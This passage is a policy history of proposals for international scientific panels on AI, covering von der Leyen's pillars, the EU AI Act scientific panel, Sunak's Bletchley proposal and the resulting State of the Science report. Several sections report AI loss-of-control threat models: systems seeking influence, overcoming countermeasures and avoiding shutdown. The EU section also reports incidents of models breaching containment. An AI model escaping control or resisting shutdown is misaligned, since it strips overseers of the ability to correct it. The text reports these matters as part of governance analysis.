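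The last pillar was an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers". Under EU law, online platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations with this status. Von der Leyen did not say who the trusted flaggers for AI would be. She compared the system to cybersecurity, where organisations that receive shared warnings can defend themselves before an attack spreads.

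She wanted reports and alerts as well as tests because, she said, nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively. Some faults will appear only after a model is on sale, and developers must then correct them quickly.

### The role of a European AI Office

Von der Leyen wanted binding rules and powers for public authorities to intervene, rather than leaving these duties to the goodwill of companies. She thought a developer's responsibility should grow with the capability and risk of its model. She suggested that a European AI Office, which the negotiators of the AI Act were then discussing, could oversee the most advanced models along the lines of her four pillars. It would work with scientists, help to develop standards and tests, act on alerts, and enforce the common rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including the AI safety institutes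 that Britain and the United States had just announced.

In seven weeks her emphasis had moved from a global panel that would inform governments to a European regulator with its own access to science. She attributed the change to the international debate. The AI Act was nearly finished, which probably also mattered. The EU could create an AI Office by its own law, whereas a global panel would have needed other governments to agree.

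### The scientific panel under the AI Act

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, and the AI Act became law that summer. *Article 68* of the Act requires the Commission to establish a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. The Commission set out the detailed rules for the panel in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*. It selects up to 60 members after an open call, and they serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms.

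The rules keep companies off the panel. During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. They also may not have a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. Former employees may join, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Industry instead has places on a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from business, civil society and academia, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

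The panel's main task is to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. Its members help to develop ways of evaluating what these models can do and advise on which of them pose a systemic risk, meaning one that could do serious harm across the EU. They also assist national authorities that ask for help. Two procedures give the panel some influence over companies:

- *Qualified alerts.* The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a model if a majority of its members agree. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the Commission can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes. The AI Office may also close the alert without acting.
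- *Requests for information.* If a third of the members agree, the panel member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission obtain documents from a developer. The AI Office may refuse. If it consents, only that member and the contributors to the task may see the documents.

This directly addresses the dispute over company seats. The developers have no part in the panel's decisions, but the panel can obtain evidence from them through a legal process that the AI Office controls.

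The European Commission announced the appointment of all 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work at universities, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a contributor to the Carnegie paper, as chair. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, is also a member.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, 2026). The AI Office asked both companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.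 At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, the members were still working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects including evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control.

The Commission's announcements about the panel, Article 68 and the 2025 regulation, which von der Leyen signed, do not mention the IPCC or her 2023 call. According to the law's own explanation, reproduced in Springlex's *Recital 151 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024), the panel should support enforcement, in particular the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models. Any connection with her proposal is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one for her remarks at Bletchley, where she described independent scientists, a system of alerts and an AI Office that would act on the alerts. The case is much weaker for the panel she proposed in September, which was to be a global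 body that included companies and considered the benefits of AI as well. At least four-fifths of the EU panel's members, by contrast, must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and their job is to help a regulator apply European law.

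## Sunak's proposal for a panel nominated by governments

Rishi Sunak made his call at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, the same day Guterres launched his Advisory Body in New York. Unlike Guterres and von der Leyen, he had an early chance to win governments' agreement, because the AI Safety Summit would open at Bletchley Park six days later. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said he would ask the summit to establish "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the attending countries and organisations, to publish a State of AI Science report. His inspiration was the IPCC, whose purpose he described as reaching an international scientific consensus.

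Sunak wanted the panel because governments had no shared understanding of AI's risks and, he argued, could not work together on them without one. Governments at the summit were to agree on the first international statement about the nature of those risks. But each new generation of models would be more advanced than the last, so the statement would soon be out of date, and the panel was to keep the shared understanding current.

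### Who would choose the experts

Sunak answered three of the five design questions, at least in outline. Experts would sit on the body and produce a report on the state of AI science, especially its risks. He did not say whether anyone had to approve the text. He also mentioned only one report, though a panel would have to publish repeatedly to keep up with changing risks.

Sunak said that governments would nominate the experts, but he did not address how the panel would be selected from the nominees, as the IPCC's rules do. If every nominee received a seat, each government would in effect appoint its own expert and could send an official. If someone else chose from a longer list of nominees, that person would have more influence over the panel than any government.

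The "organisations attending" could nominate members as well as governments, and they included AI companies. On a literal reading, Google DeepMind, whose chief executive was on the guest list, could have put a name forward. That day, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the philosopher Carissa Véliz said that technology executives could provide input but had conflicts of interest too deep for them to advise governments on regulation. A right to nominate is weaker than the company seats von der Leyen had suggested, since a company might nominate a university scientist, but without rules on conflicts of interest it might also nominate its own head of research.

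Political influence was the other danger. Suleyman and Schmidt had not wanted "political appointees or diplomats" to lead their panel. The day after Sunak spoke, Suleyman and colleagues added that the panel should have stable funding so that its analysis could be completely independent. Sunak offered no such safeguard, but his panel could still have met their standard if governments had nominated scientists and then taken no part in the writing.

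The method of nomination also limited how global the panel could be. Britain drew up the guest list. It expected around 100 participants, including political leaders, companies and experts, according to *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023). A country not invited to the summit would have no nominee. One test of success in Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) was therefore whether the summit began a process that gave due prominence to the global South and other states with little AI capacity.

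### The invitation to China

Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Sandle reported that Sunak could not guarantee China would come. China's attendance also mattered for the panel, because only those attending could nominate experts.

His argument is strong for an assessment, which requires governments to agree about evidence but not to trust each other with secrets. Chinese laboratories do some of the research such a report has to cover, and Beijing could easily dismiss findings that its own scientists had no part in. The argument is weaker for testing models. Sunak said in the same speech that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and they are unlikely to share those assessments with a rival. A panel that included Chinese nominees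 would have to rely mostly on published research.

China attended the summit. In his speech there on 2 November, Sunak said that those who had opposed inviting China were wrong, according to the text published by the UK government (2023).

### Evidence first, laws later

The panel was part of a policy of understanding AI before regulating it. Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", first because his government would always presume in favour of encouraging innovation as a matter of principle. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A good report from the panel would weaken only this second reason, so a government that held to the first could still decline to legislate.

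Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute also rejected the second reason. He told the University of Oxford that it left out a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He pointed out that the EU had made rules for automated data processing in 1995, long before today's technology, by starting from the values it wanted to protect. His point holds for familiar harms such as discrimination, which a law can forbid however a machine produces it. Sunak's doubts are more reasonable for AI abilities that nobody has yet observed, although a law can require companies to test for these without specifying what they will find.

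Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) thought it right to establish the facts before choosing a remedy and to seek an international response to a technology that crosses borders. But he asked whether Britain could lead the world to a position before it had fully worked out its own.

Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute, a British government body to test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. At the time only the developers tested their models, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". The institute would produce new evidence, while the panel, if it followed the IPCC, would review existing evidence. He promised to make the institute's work available to the world, so the panel could have used it. Matt Clifford,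 his representative for the summit, wrote that public bodies now needed to build this capacity internationally. Chatham House suggested that the institute might eventually be the precursor of an independent, international body like the IPCC. It would have to change a good deal first, since it belonged to one government.

The institute relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. Sunak announced in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access, but no law required them to give it. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, used driverless taxis in San Francisco to show why this might not be enough. Their dangerous behaviour was already generating data, which he wanted researchers working under "the IPCC equivalent for AI" to investigate independently of the operators. If the companies refused to share the data, he said, regulation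 might be needed. Some of the evidence Sunak wanted before legislating may therefore be impossible to get without a law.

### The earlier idea of an agency in London

Press reports in June 2023 had described a more ambitious plan than a panel. On 3 June *The Times* reported that Sunak was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA, according to Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023). Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* also reported that he hoped for a London watchdog and planned to raise the idea on his visit to President Biden. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* listed three parts to his plan: a summit, a watchdog similar to the IAEA and an international research body linked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

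In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak said that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but he did not mention an agency, the IAEA or CERN. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* reasonably interpreted the speech as an offer to host a global regulator.

There is good evidence that Sunak wanted an international regulatory role for London, but it is much less certain that he ever settled on an agency like the IAEA. *The Times* called such an agency one of several ideas under consideration. An unnamed ally quoted in Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* said the first step was for countries to agree a joint approach.

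By October Sunak was proposing a panel with no regulatory role and a national institute that would share its findings. He did not say what had become of his June idea for an inspectorate like the IAEA, and no source here establishes why it disappeared. Several obstacles could explain the retreat. Critics had told Bloomberg in June that Britain had less influence outside the EU, and noted that it was absent when American and EU officials discussed AI safeguards in Sweden in May. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), published on the summit's second day, described the US as unwilling to cede much leadership on AI. An inspectorate would also have needed a treaty, which governments could hardly have negotiated in five months.

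Sunak may have changed his methods more than his aims. His government had already published a "pro-innovation" policy on AI regulation in March, so he was reluctant to legislate at home before the talk of a watchdog began. The institute also preserved part of the June ambition, since the UK government announced at its launch that he wanted it to be a "global hub on AI safety".

### The risks he named

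Most of the dangers Sunak described in his speech involved people misusing AI. He warned that it could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that terrorist groups could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. Finally, he said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. His list of dangers did not include the inequality between countries that concerned Guterres, or any threat to jobs.

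Like von der Leyen, Sunak quoted the extinction statement of May 2023, but he qualified it more. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk at present, that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to act because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He had taken a firmer line in diplomacy. A week earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he wanted the summit's participants to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

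The case for preparing for unlikely disasters is the same whoever gives the warning, and Gill thought Covid had shown how strong it was. But preparing for them takes attention from other problems. At a Royal Society event the day before the speech, experts complained that talk of existential risk distracted from harms already happening, Computer Weekly reported. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school called the existential fears misplaced and worried more about systems that decide who gets a loan or a place in education. Tarassenko doubted that anyone could learn much about long-term risks without data, and suggested studying today's failures to prepare for later ones. Natasha McCarthy of the Royal Academy of Engineering wanted governments to manage both current and long-term risks. Sunak's institute could in principle have done so, since its remit included bias as well as extreme risks.

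### The government's papers on likelihood

Sunak said he was taking the "highly unusual step" of publishing the government's own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence community. The analysis, published as *Frontier AI* (2023), consisted of a discussion paper and two annexes, dated 25 October on the publication page. Officials wrote the documents to inform the summit and stated that the documents did not represent government policy. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, commented on the discussion paper without endorsing it.

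That paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covered harms to society, misuse and loss of control. It described two ways people might lose control. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI was cheaper or more effective, until taking them back became too costly. Or an AI system might act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Officials judged that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility. The paper gave no probability and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

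Officials were also cautious about the first danger Sunak named, that AI could help someone obtain a biological or chemical weapon. They wrote that it remained unclear whether frontier AI gave such a person more help than a web search, because studies did not yet compare the two.

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Officials found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, but added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. This is a weak claim, and it does not mean that anyone had found the threat probable. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace attempts to limit the danger, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence,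 roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Officials also noted that many who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it. This weakens Sunak's appeal to the developers' warnings, though scientists without such an interest had also signed the extinction statement.

Annex A also contained five scenarios for 2030. In one, freely available AI agents surprise the world late in the decade, and in another, automation causes unemployment and a public backlash. Officials left out any largely benign scenario because they wanted to test policies against difficult conditions, so the scenarios can't be used to estimate how likely a good outcome was.

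The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments and was the most precise. Its terms for likelihood had fixed meanings, much like the IPCC's. "Almost certain" meant 95 to 100%, for instance, and "unlikely" 25 to 35%. Officials expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones over the following 18 months. It would almost certainly help less skilled attackers do things that had been beyond them, but was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. Obtaining materials would almost certainly remain an obstacle for terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks.

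Officials ranked digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images highest for both likelihood and impact up to 2025. They did not list loss of control among the most significant risks for that period. Sunak had begun with the most destructive forms of misuse, but Annex B put the most likely harms first. Mittelstadt was relieved that the papers covered near-term risks more than he had expected, but called the lack of attention to AI's environmental impact a huge oversight.

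### Whether the IPCC is too slow a model

Sunak justified his panel by the "breath taking speed" of AI, yet he modelled it on the IPCC, whose last cycle of reports took almost eight years. Chatham House noted that critics fault the IPCC for being slow and having no binding force, but thought a similar approach could still help governments that knew too little about AI. DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying, two days before Sunak's speech, that the world had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change and must not repeat the delay with AI. Much of that delay came after the IPCC's first report in 1990, as governments took decades to act on emissions. A faster panel would not have made governments act sooner on climate change, and would not make them do so on AI.

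Sunak asked for a report on the state of the science, which can be much shorter than the IPCC's volumes and appear more often. Suleyman and Schmidt likewise wanted regular and timely assessments from a body with a narrow subject. Annex A is modest evidence that this was feasible, because officials had consulted dozens of experts and reviewed the research in about six months, but they did not have to reconcile the views of different governments.

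The report that followed the summit supports much of this reply. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first full edition, appeared 15 months after Sunak's speech. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* covered the second edition, which came out about a year later.

A report produced quickly may still lack the authority that government approval would give it. Not everyone values that authority. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, a response to the summit from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, dismissed the IPCC's assessments as "supposedly authoritative". Sunak did not say whether he preferred a quick report or one approved by governments.

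Even an annual report may lag behind the technology. The forecasts in Annex B covered only 18 months, most of which had passed by the time the first full edition came out. A panel that reviews published research will also learn of a new ability only after someone has found it and written about it. Testing by the AI Safety Institute could shorten that delay if companies gave it early access to their models and it could publish its findings.

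## What the countries at Bletchley Park agreed

Britain was already negotiating what the summit would agree when Sunak announced his panel on 26 October. It had sent the participating countries a draft communique dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch described the draft and some of its accompanying papers on 19 October. One of these papers proposed an international panel of academics to compile an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. Each country at the summit would nominate its own experts, who would summarise existing research and not produce new material.

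Sunak's speech set looser terms than this paper. He spoke of experts, who need not be academics, let organisations as well as countries nominate them, and did not say that the report would be annual. In an article for *The Irish Times* on 30 October, Sunak (2023) again proposed that a global panel, "nominated by those attending the summit", publish the report. Three days later, the panel was no longer responsible for publishing it.

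In the October papers, as Bloomberg described them, Britain wanted a group of people, a yearly document and a follow-up meeting every six months. The European Commission was pressing for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety and wanted any common approach to fit EU legislation. The papers did not propose an organisation with its own budget, staff or legal status.

### From the draft to the Bletchley Declaration

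Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It kept the warning of "catastrophic" harm that Sunak had wanted, but the negotiators had softened several phrases around it.

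| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | The "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models | Their "most significant capabilities" |
| Control | Systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What developers are building | "Potentially dangerous" capabilities | "Potentially harmful" systems |
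| How people design and use AI | It "must be" safe and human-centric | It "should be" safe and human-centric |

The most substantial change was to the wording on control. The draft described an AI system that acts to gain influence at people's expense, one of the two routes to loss of control in the British discussion paper. The final text refers instead to alignment, which means that a system does what people intend. An ordinary design fault can cause a failure of alignment even if the system has no tendency to seek influence, so a government that thought the draft's scenario far-fetched could accept the new wording. It is not publicly known who asked for the changes. British officials may not have minded the stronger language, because the government's press release that day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still used the phrase "potentially dangerous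 frontier AI capabilities".

In the Declaration, the countries resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", which would include existing and new collaboration between governments and help give policymakers the best available science. The Declaration did not provide for an expert panel, and it gave the network no members, chair, staff or report to write. The network could consist of existing institutes exchanging their results. Unlike the IPCC, it would also produce new research. In its press release, the British government presented the network as building on its new AI Safety Institute.

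The other commitments were also loose. Each country would develop its own policies according to risk, and they would collaborate "as appropriate", accepting that their approaches might differ. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

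### Whose risks the countries recognised

Sunak's list of risks is the closest to the Declaration's. Like Sunak, the countries traced the dangers of frontier AI to intentional misuse and problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI could amplify disinformation. They left out the particular crimes he had named, such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not mention human extinction, although Sunak and von der Leyen had both quoted the extinction statement in their speeches.

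Guterres's concerns appear in the declaration, but in a weaker form. The countries called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", and they supported helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. They listed employment among the areas where AI was already in use and posed risks, but did not discuss job losses. The declaration does not mention government surveillance, AI in weapons or the concentration of expertise in a few companies. The first two would have been awkward subjects for a text that needed the consent of both China and the United States, though there is no evidence that anyone proposed them.

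Von der Leyen had asked for a body that would study benefits as well as risks, and the Declaration opens with the benefits. The countries also placed their shared understanding of frontier risks within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies". She had described her panel's purpose in almost the same words in her address to the European Parliament, though this does not establish that the drafters took the phrase from her.

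The countries affirmed the need to act on everyday harms and welcomed other forums' work on them, but they set a joint agenda only for frontier AI. The report they supported the next day was also limited to frontier AI.

### A report with advisers

The expert panel had a smaller role in the Chair's statement of 2 November, which the UK government published as *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, the countries represented had agreed to support the development of an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, with support from a group of leading AI academics. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries and other partner countries would advise on the report. Britain would also set up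 a secretariat to organise the work.

The main reduction from Sunak's proposal was in the role of governments' nominees. In his speech they were to publish the report, but under the Chair's statement they advise the people who write it.

| Choice | IPCC | October draft papers | Sunak's speech, 26 October | Chair's statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the body? | States, while researchers write the reports | Academics from different countries | Experts on a "truly global" panel | Bengio and a group of academics as writers; country representatives as advisers |
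| Who chooses them? | Governments elect the Bureau, which selects authors from nominees and others | Each participating country nominates its own experts | Participating countries and organisations nominate | Britain chose Bengio; left open for the other writers |
| What does it cover? | Climate science, effects and responses | AI safety | The state of AI science, especially risks | Capabilities and risks of frontier AI |
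| What does it produce? | Large assessments over several years, and special reports | An annual summary of existing research | A State of AI Science report | One report before the next AI Safety Summit |
| Who must approve the result? | Governments, line by line for the summary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The scope also became narrower. The writers were to review the latest research on frontier models, which excluded most of the less advanced systems already used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. They were to cover risks and capabilities, but not the benefits of AI as a separate subject.

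The plan kept two features of the IPCC. The writers would summarise existing research and identify priorities for further work without producing new material, and they would inform policy without making policy or regulatory recommendations. The Chair's statement does not include the IPCC's review procedure. Country representatives could advise the writers, but the statement contains no rule on how the writers should handle the advice.

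The deadline was ambiguous because the report was due before the next AI Safety Summit, and the countries had planned two. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host the next in-person one after a year. The Chair's statement commits countries to only one report, not to the annual series in the October papers. But Britain said the aim was to sustain a shared understanding as AI capabilities grew, which would be hard with a single report, and later editions followed.

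### What the change gained and lost

Keeping the nominees out of the writing made practical sense. A panel with one member from each country would have had about 30 authors whom nobody had chosen as a team, and it would have needed a rule for settling their disagreements. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, as of July 2025, shows that Brazil, India and China nominated professors, while the United States had a lawyer from its Department of Commerce and Türkiye an official responsible for EU and foreign relations. These people may be good advisers on what governments need to know, but several of them would be unlikely authors of a review of machine-learning research. Governments knew the role was advisory, though, and might have sent more scientists to a panel that had to write.

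A writing group under one chair could also start sooner, though governments would have less reason to regard its findings as their own. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), later recommended that the UN run a separate assessment over a cycle of several years, with member states deeply involved. They argued that such involvement gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy, builds relationships among policymakers and makes them more willing to act. They warned that scientists writing alone under the UN's name could lose these benefits and still produce a diluted account of the risks. On this view, governments need both the UN assessment and a quicker one of the kind agreed at Bletchley.

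The new arrangement also gave Britain a larger role in the report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio, and its officials would staff the secretariat. The department belonged to a government that was reluctant to regulate AI. This does not show that Britain meant to influence the findings, and Bengio had more to lose than most people from putting his name to a slanted report. But the Chair's statement sets out no safeguards to support the word "independent", such as a procedure for selecting the other academics, a policy on conflicts of interest or a source of money outside one government.

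Britain intended the report's analysis to inform the UN Advisory Body and complement the work of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The timing limited its use to the UN, because Guterres had asked his advisers for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year and Bengio had only just accepted the job.

### What Sunak claimed on 2 November

Sunak described the outcome more favourably at the close of the summit. In Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he recalled proposing "a truly global expert panel to publish a State of AI Science report" and said, "Today, at this summit, the whole international community has agreed." He said that the IPCC had inspired the idea and that every country had committed to nominating experts, with the support of the UN Secretary-General.

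He was wrong about the panel's task. The countries had agreed to support a report, and the panel he said would publish it was only meant to advise. He was more accurate a few sentences later, when he announced that Bengio would chair the production of the "inaugural report", though a listener could easily have concluded that Bengio would chair the panel.

The Chair's statement lists 29 countries and the European Union, while the UN has 193 member states, so "the whole international community" was also an exaggeration. Guterres was at Bletchley Park that day and spoke in favour of a universal approach through the UN, so his support for one report is not evidence that the unlisted countries agreed to it.

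*AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's notes on the second day's ministerial roundtables, concludes that countries "should nominate representatives" to the Expert Advisory Panel. That reads more like a request than a record of promises already made. Most countries did nominate someone, but in July 2025 the membership list still had "awaiting nomination" beside Australia and the Philippines. This may mean that an earlier member had left.

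Britain described the countries' position on the report in several ways. In the Chair's statement, they "agreed to support" its development. In the longer UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all countries present "welcomed the UK's initiative", while digital ministers were pleased to commit to working together on it. The mildest wording, "welcomed", could describe a British project that other countries liked. Britain also wrote both texts as chair, whereas the countries agreed the Declaration among themselves. No other government appears to have disputed the British account.

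At least one critic, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, accepted Sunak's account and attacked the summit for an agreement among like-minded governments to establish an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The Chair's statement contains nothing that large, and neither it nor the Declaration mentions the IPCC. The agreement those governments made that day was about testing.

A week later, the government described the outcome more accurately in a ministerial statement to Parliament, as a report led by Bengio that would "collate and distil" the latest insight from around the world.

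### Who took part on the second day

All the delegations met together on the first day. For the second, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) announced a meeting between the Prime Minister and a "small group of governments, companies and experts". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak was due to chair one session with political leaders and another that would add companies, academics and civil society. British ministers held separate roundtables on the second day.

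The leaders' meeting produced an agreement to collaborate on testing new AI models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain as participants, but not China. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

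VOA reported that China did not take part in the second day of the summit. But according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, China's science ministry said on 3 November that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. He had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries, and Sunak avoided the question when a journalist asked why China had been excluded.

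The ministry's statement is the best evidence, since it concerned its own official and Britain did not deny it. It is less clear which meeting Wu attended. Reuters linked the statement to the meeting that Sunak chaired, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the University of Southampton, placed Wu at the closed-door meetings of government leaders. But the Chinese ministry referred to a ministerial meeting, and ministers also held their own roundtables, one of which discussed the State of the Science report. Oliver Dowden, the British Deputy Prime Minister, had said the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions for like-minded countries. Wu may well have attended a roundtable rather than the leaders' session, which would make both accounts partly right.

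China did not support the testing agreement, which touched on national security, and its ministry would not tell Reuters why. The Chair's statement lists China among the countries that supported the report, a review of published research, and Beijing later nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the Expert Advisory Panel.

### Why Mexico is on only one of the lists

The Chair's statement lists one country that the Declaration does not, Mexico. There appears to be no public explanation. The list of confirmed participants in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), last updated on 31 October, does not include Mexico, so the Mexican delegation may have confirmed late or arrived without authority to endorse the Declaration on the first day. This is a guess, weakened by the fact that Chile was also missing from the list but did agree to the Declaration.

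A clerical error on the Chair's list is less likely, because Britain later counted Mexico among 30 nations it had invited to the summit, and Mexico has a member on the Expert Advisory Panel. The British government still did not list Mexico as a supporter when it updated the Declaration's web page in February 2025.

New Zealand was on the list of confirmed participants but not on either list of countries published after the summit. It joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024 and also has a member on the panel. These differences had little practical effect, since countries evidently did not have to support the Declaration to advise on the report.

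### Whether anyone resisted a standing body

No public evidence identifies a government that opposed a standing panel at Bletchley. The October papers, the published texts and the press reports record no objection, vote or rejected draft. It is unclear whether Britain gave up the larger role for its panel under pressure or because its officials found a writing group more practical.

The Declaration refers five times to existing forums as places to discuss AI's effects, cooperate, support research or hold a global dialogue, which suggests some reluctance to create new institutions. Several governments had reasons to want this language. The United States was unwilling to cede much leadership on AI, as Bloomberg reported that day. France, Japan and the European Commission had invested in the Hiroshima Process, and Guterres had launched his own Advisory Body a week earlier. But a country can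 favour existing forums either because it dislikes the idea of a new panel or because it wants credit for work already under way.

The UK government's (2023) closing press release suggests that the report was not a priority for most participants. It included reactions from eight national governments, the European Commission, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most welcomed the AI Safety Institute or cooperation on testing, and von der Leyen listed her four pillars. Outside the British government, only Bengio mentioned the report, saying he was pleased to work with colleagues from around the world on the latest evidence. The press release was mainly about testing, so Britain may have asked only for comments on that. Still, there was probably little organised resistance to a proposal that attracted so little attention.

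### How commentators judged the outcome

Gill had called the summit a bold gamble beforehand. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written afterwards, Gill thought Sunak could "justifiably point to some successes". The American vice president, the President of the European Commission and the heads of leading AI companies had come, and Sunak seemed to have survived the controversy over inviting China. Gill doubted that voters would notice. Attendance is a fair measure of Britain's ability to bring people together, but it is poor evidence of what they agreed.

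Meyer (2023) took a middle position on the agreement in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*. The case for calling it a start is that the United States and China accepted the same description of frontier risks, including catastrophic ones, so negotiators of later agreements would not have to begin by arguing over whether the risks existed. On the first day, Wu and Gina Raimondo, the American Secretary of Commerce, had both called for cooperation from the same stage.

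The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that the summit had also spurred others to act faster. It cited three events from the days before the meeting. The White House issued an executive order requiring certain companies to disclose information about training and testing their most powerful models, the G7 released a draft code of conduct for developers, and the UN appointed its advisers. The argument is plausible for the White House, since a deadline can hurry officials and Washington had an obvious interest in having something to present. It is weaker for the G7 and the UN, because the G7 had begun the Hiroshima Process in May, before Sunak announced the summit, and Guterres had promised his advisory board in July.

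Critics objected that the countries had committed to very little. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised a "glaring international divergence" and a lack of steps towards regulation. The British summary of the discussions supports the complaint about regulation. Several participants thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that governments might presume some models dangerous until developers proved them safe, or test models during training. Countries put off all of these ideas to later summits. Sunak could reply that he had wanted evidence before regulation, which is a reasonable defence of the Declaration but makes the loss of an annual panel harder to justify.

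Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative future risks at the expense of existing harms. Many participants shared some of this concern. According to the Chair's summary, they disagreed about which risks should come first but wanted governments to tackle current harms as energetically as frontier risks. They raised election interference, bias, inequality and the dominance of a few companies. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, which partly addressed some countries' worries about being left behind. But the summit commissioned no comparable assessment of everyday harms, and Bengio's mandate covered them only if they came from frontier AI.

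## How the State of the Science report is produced

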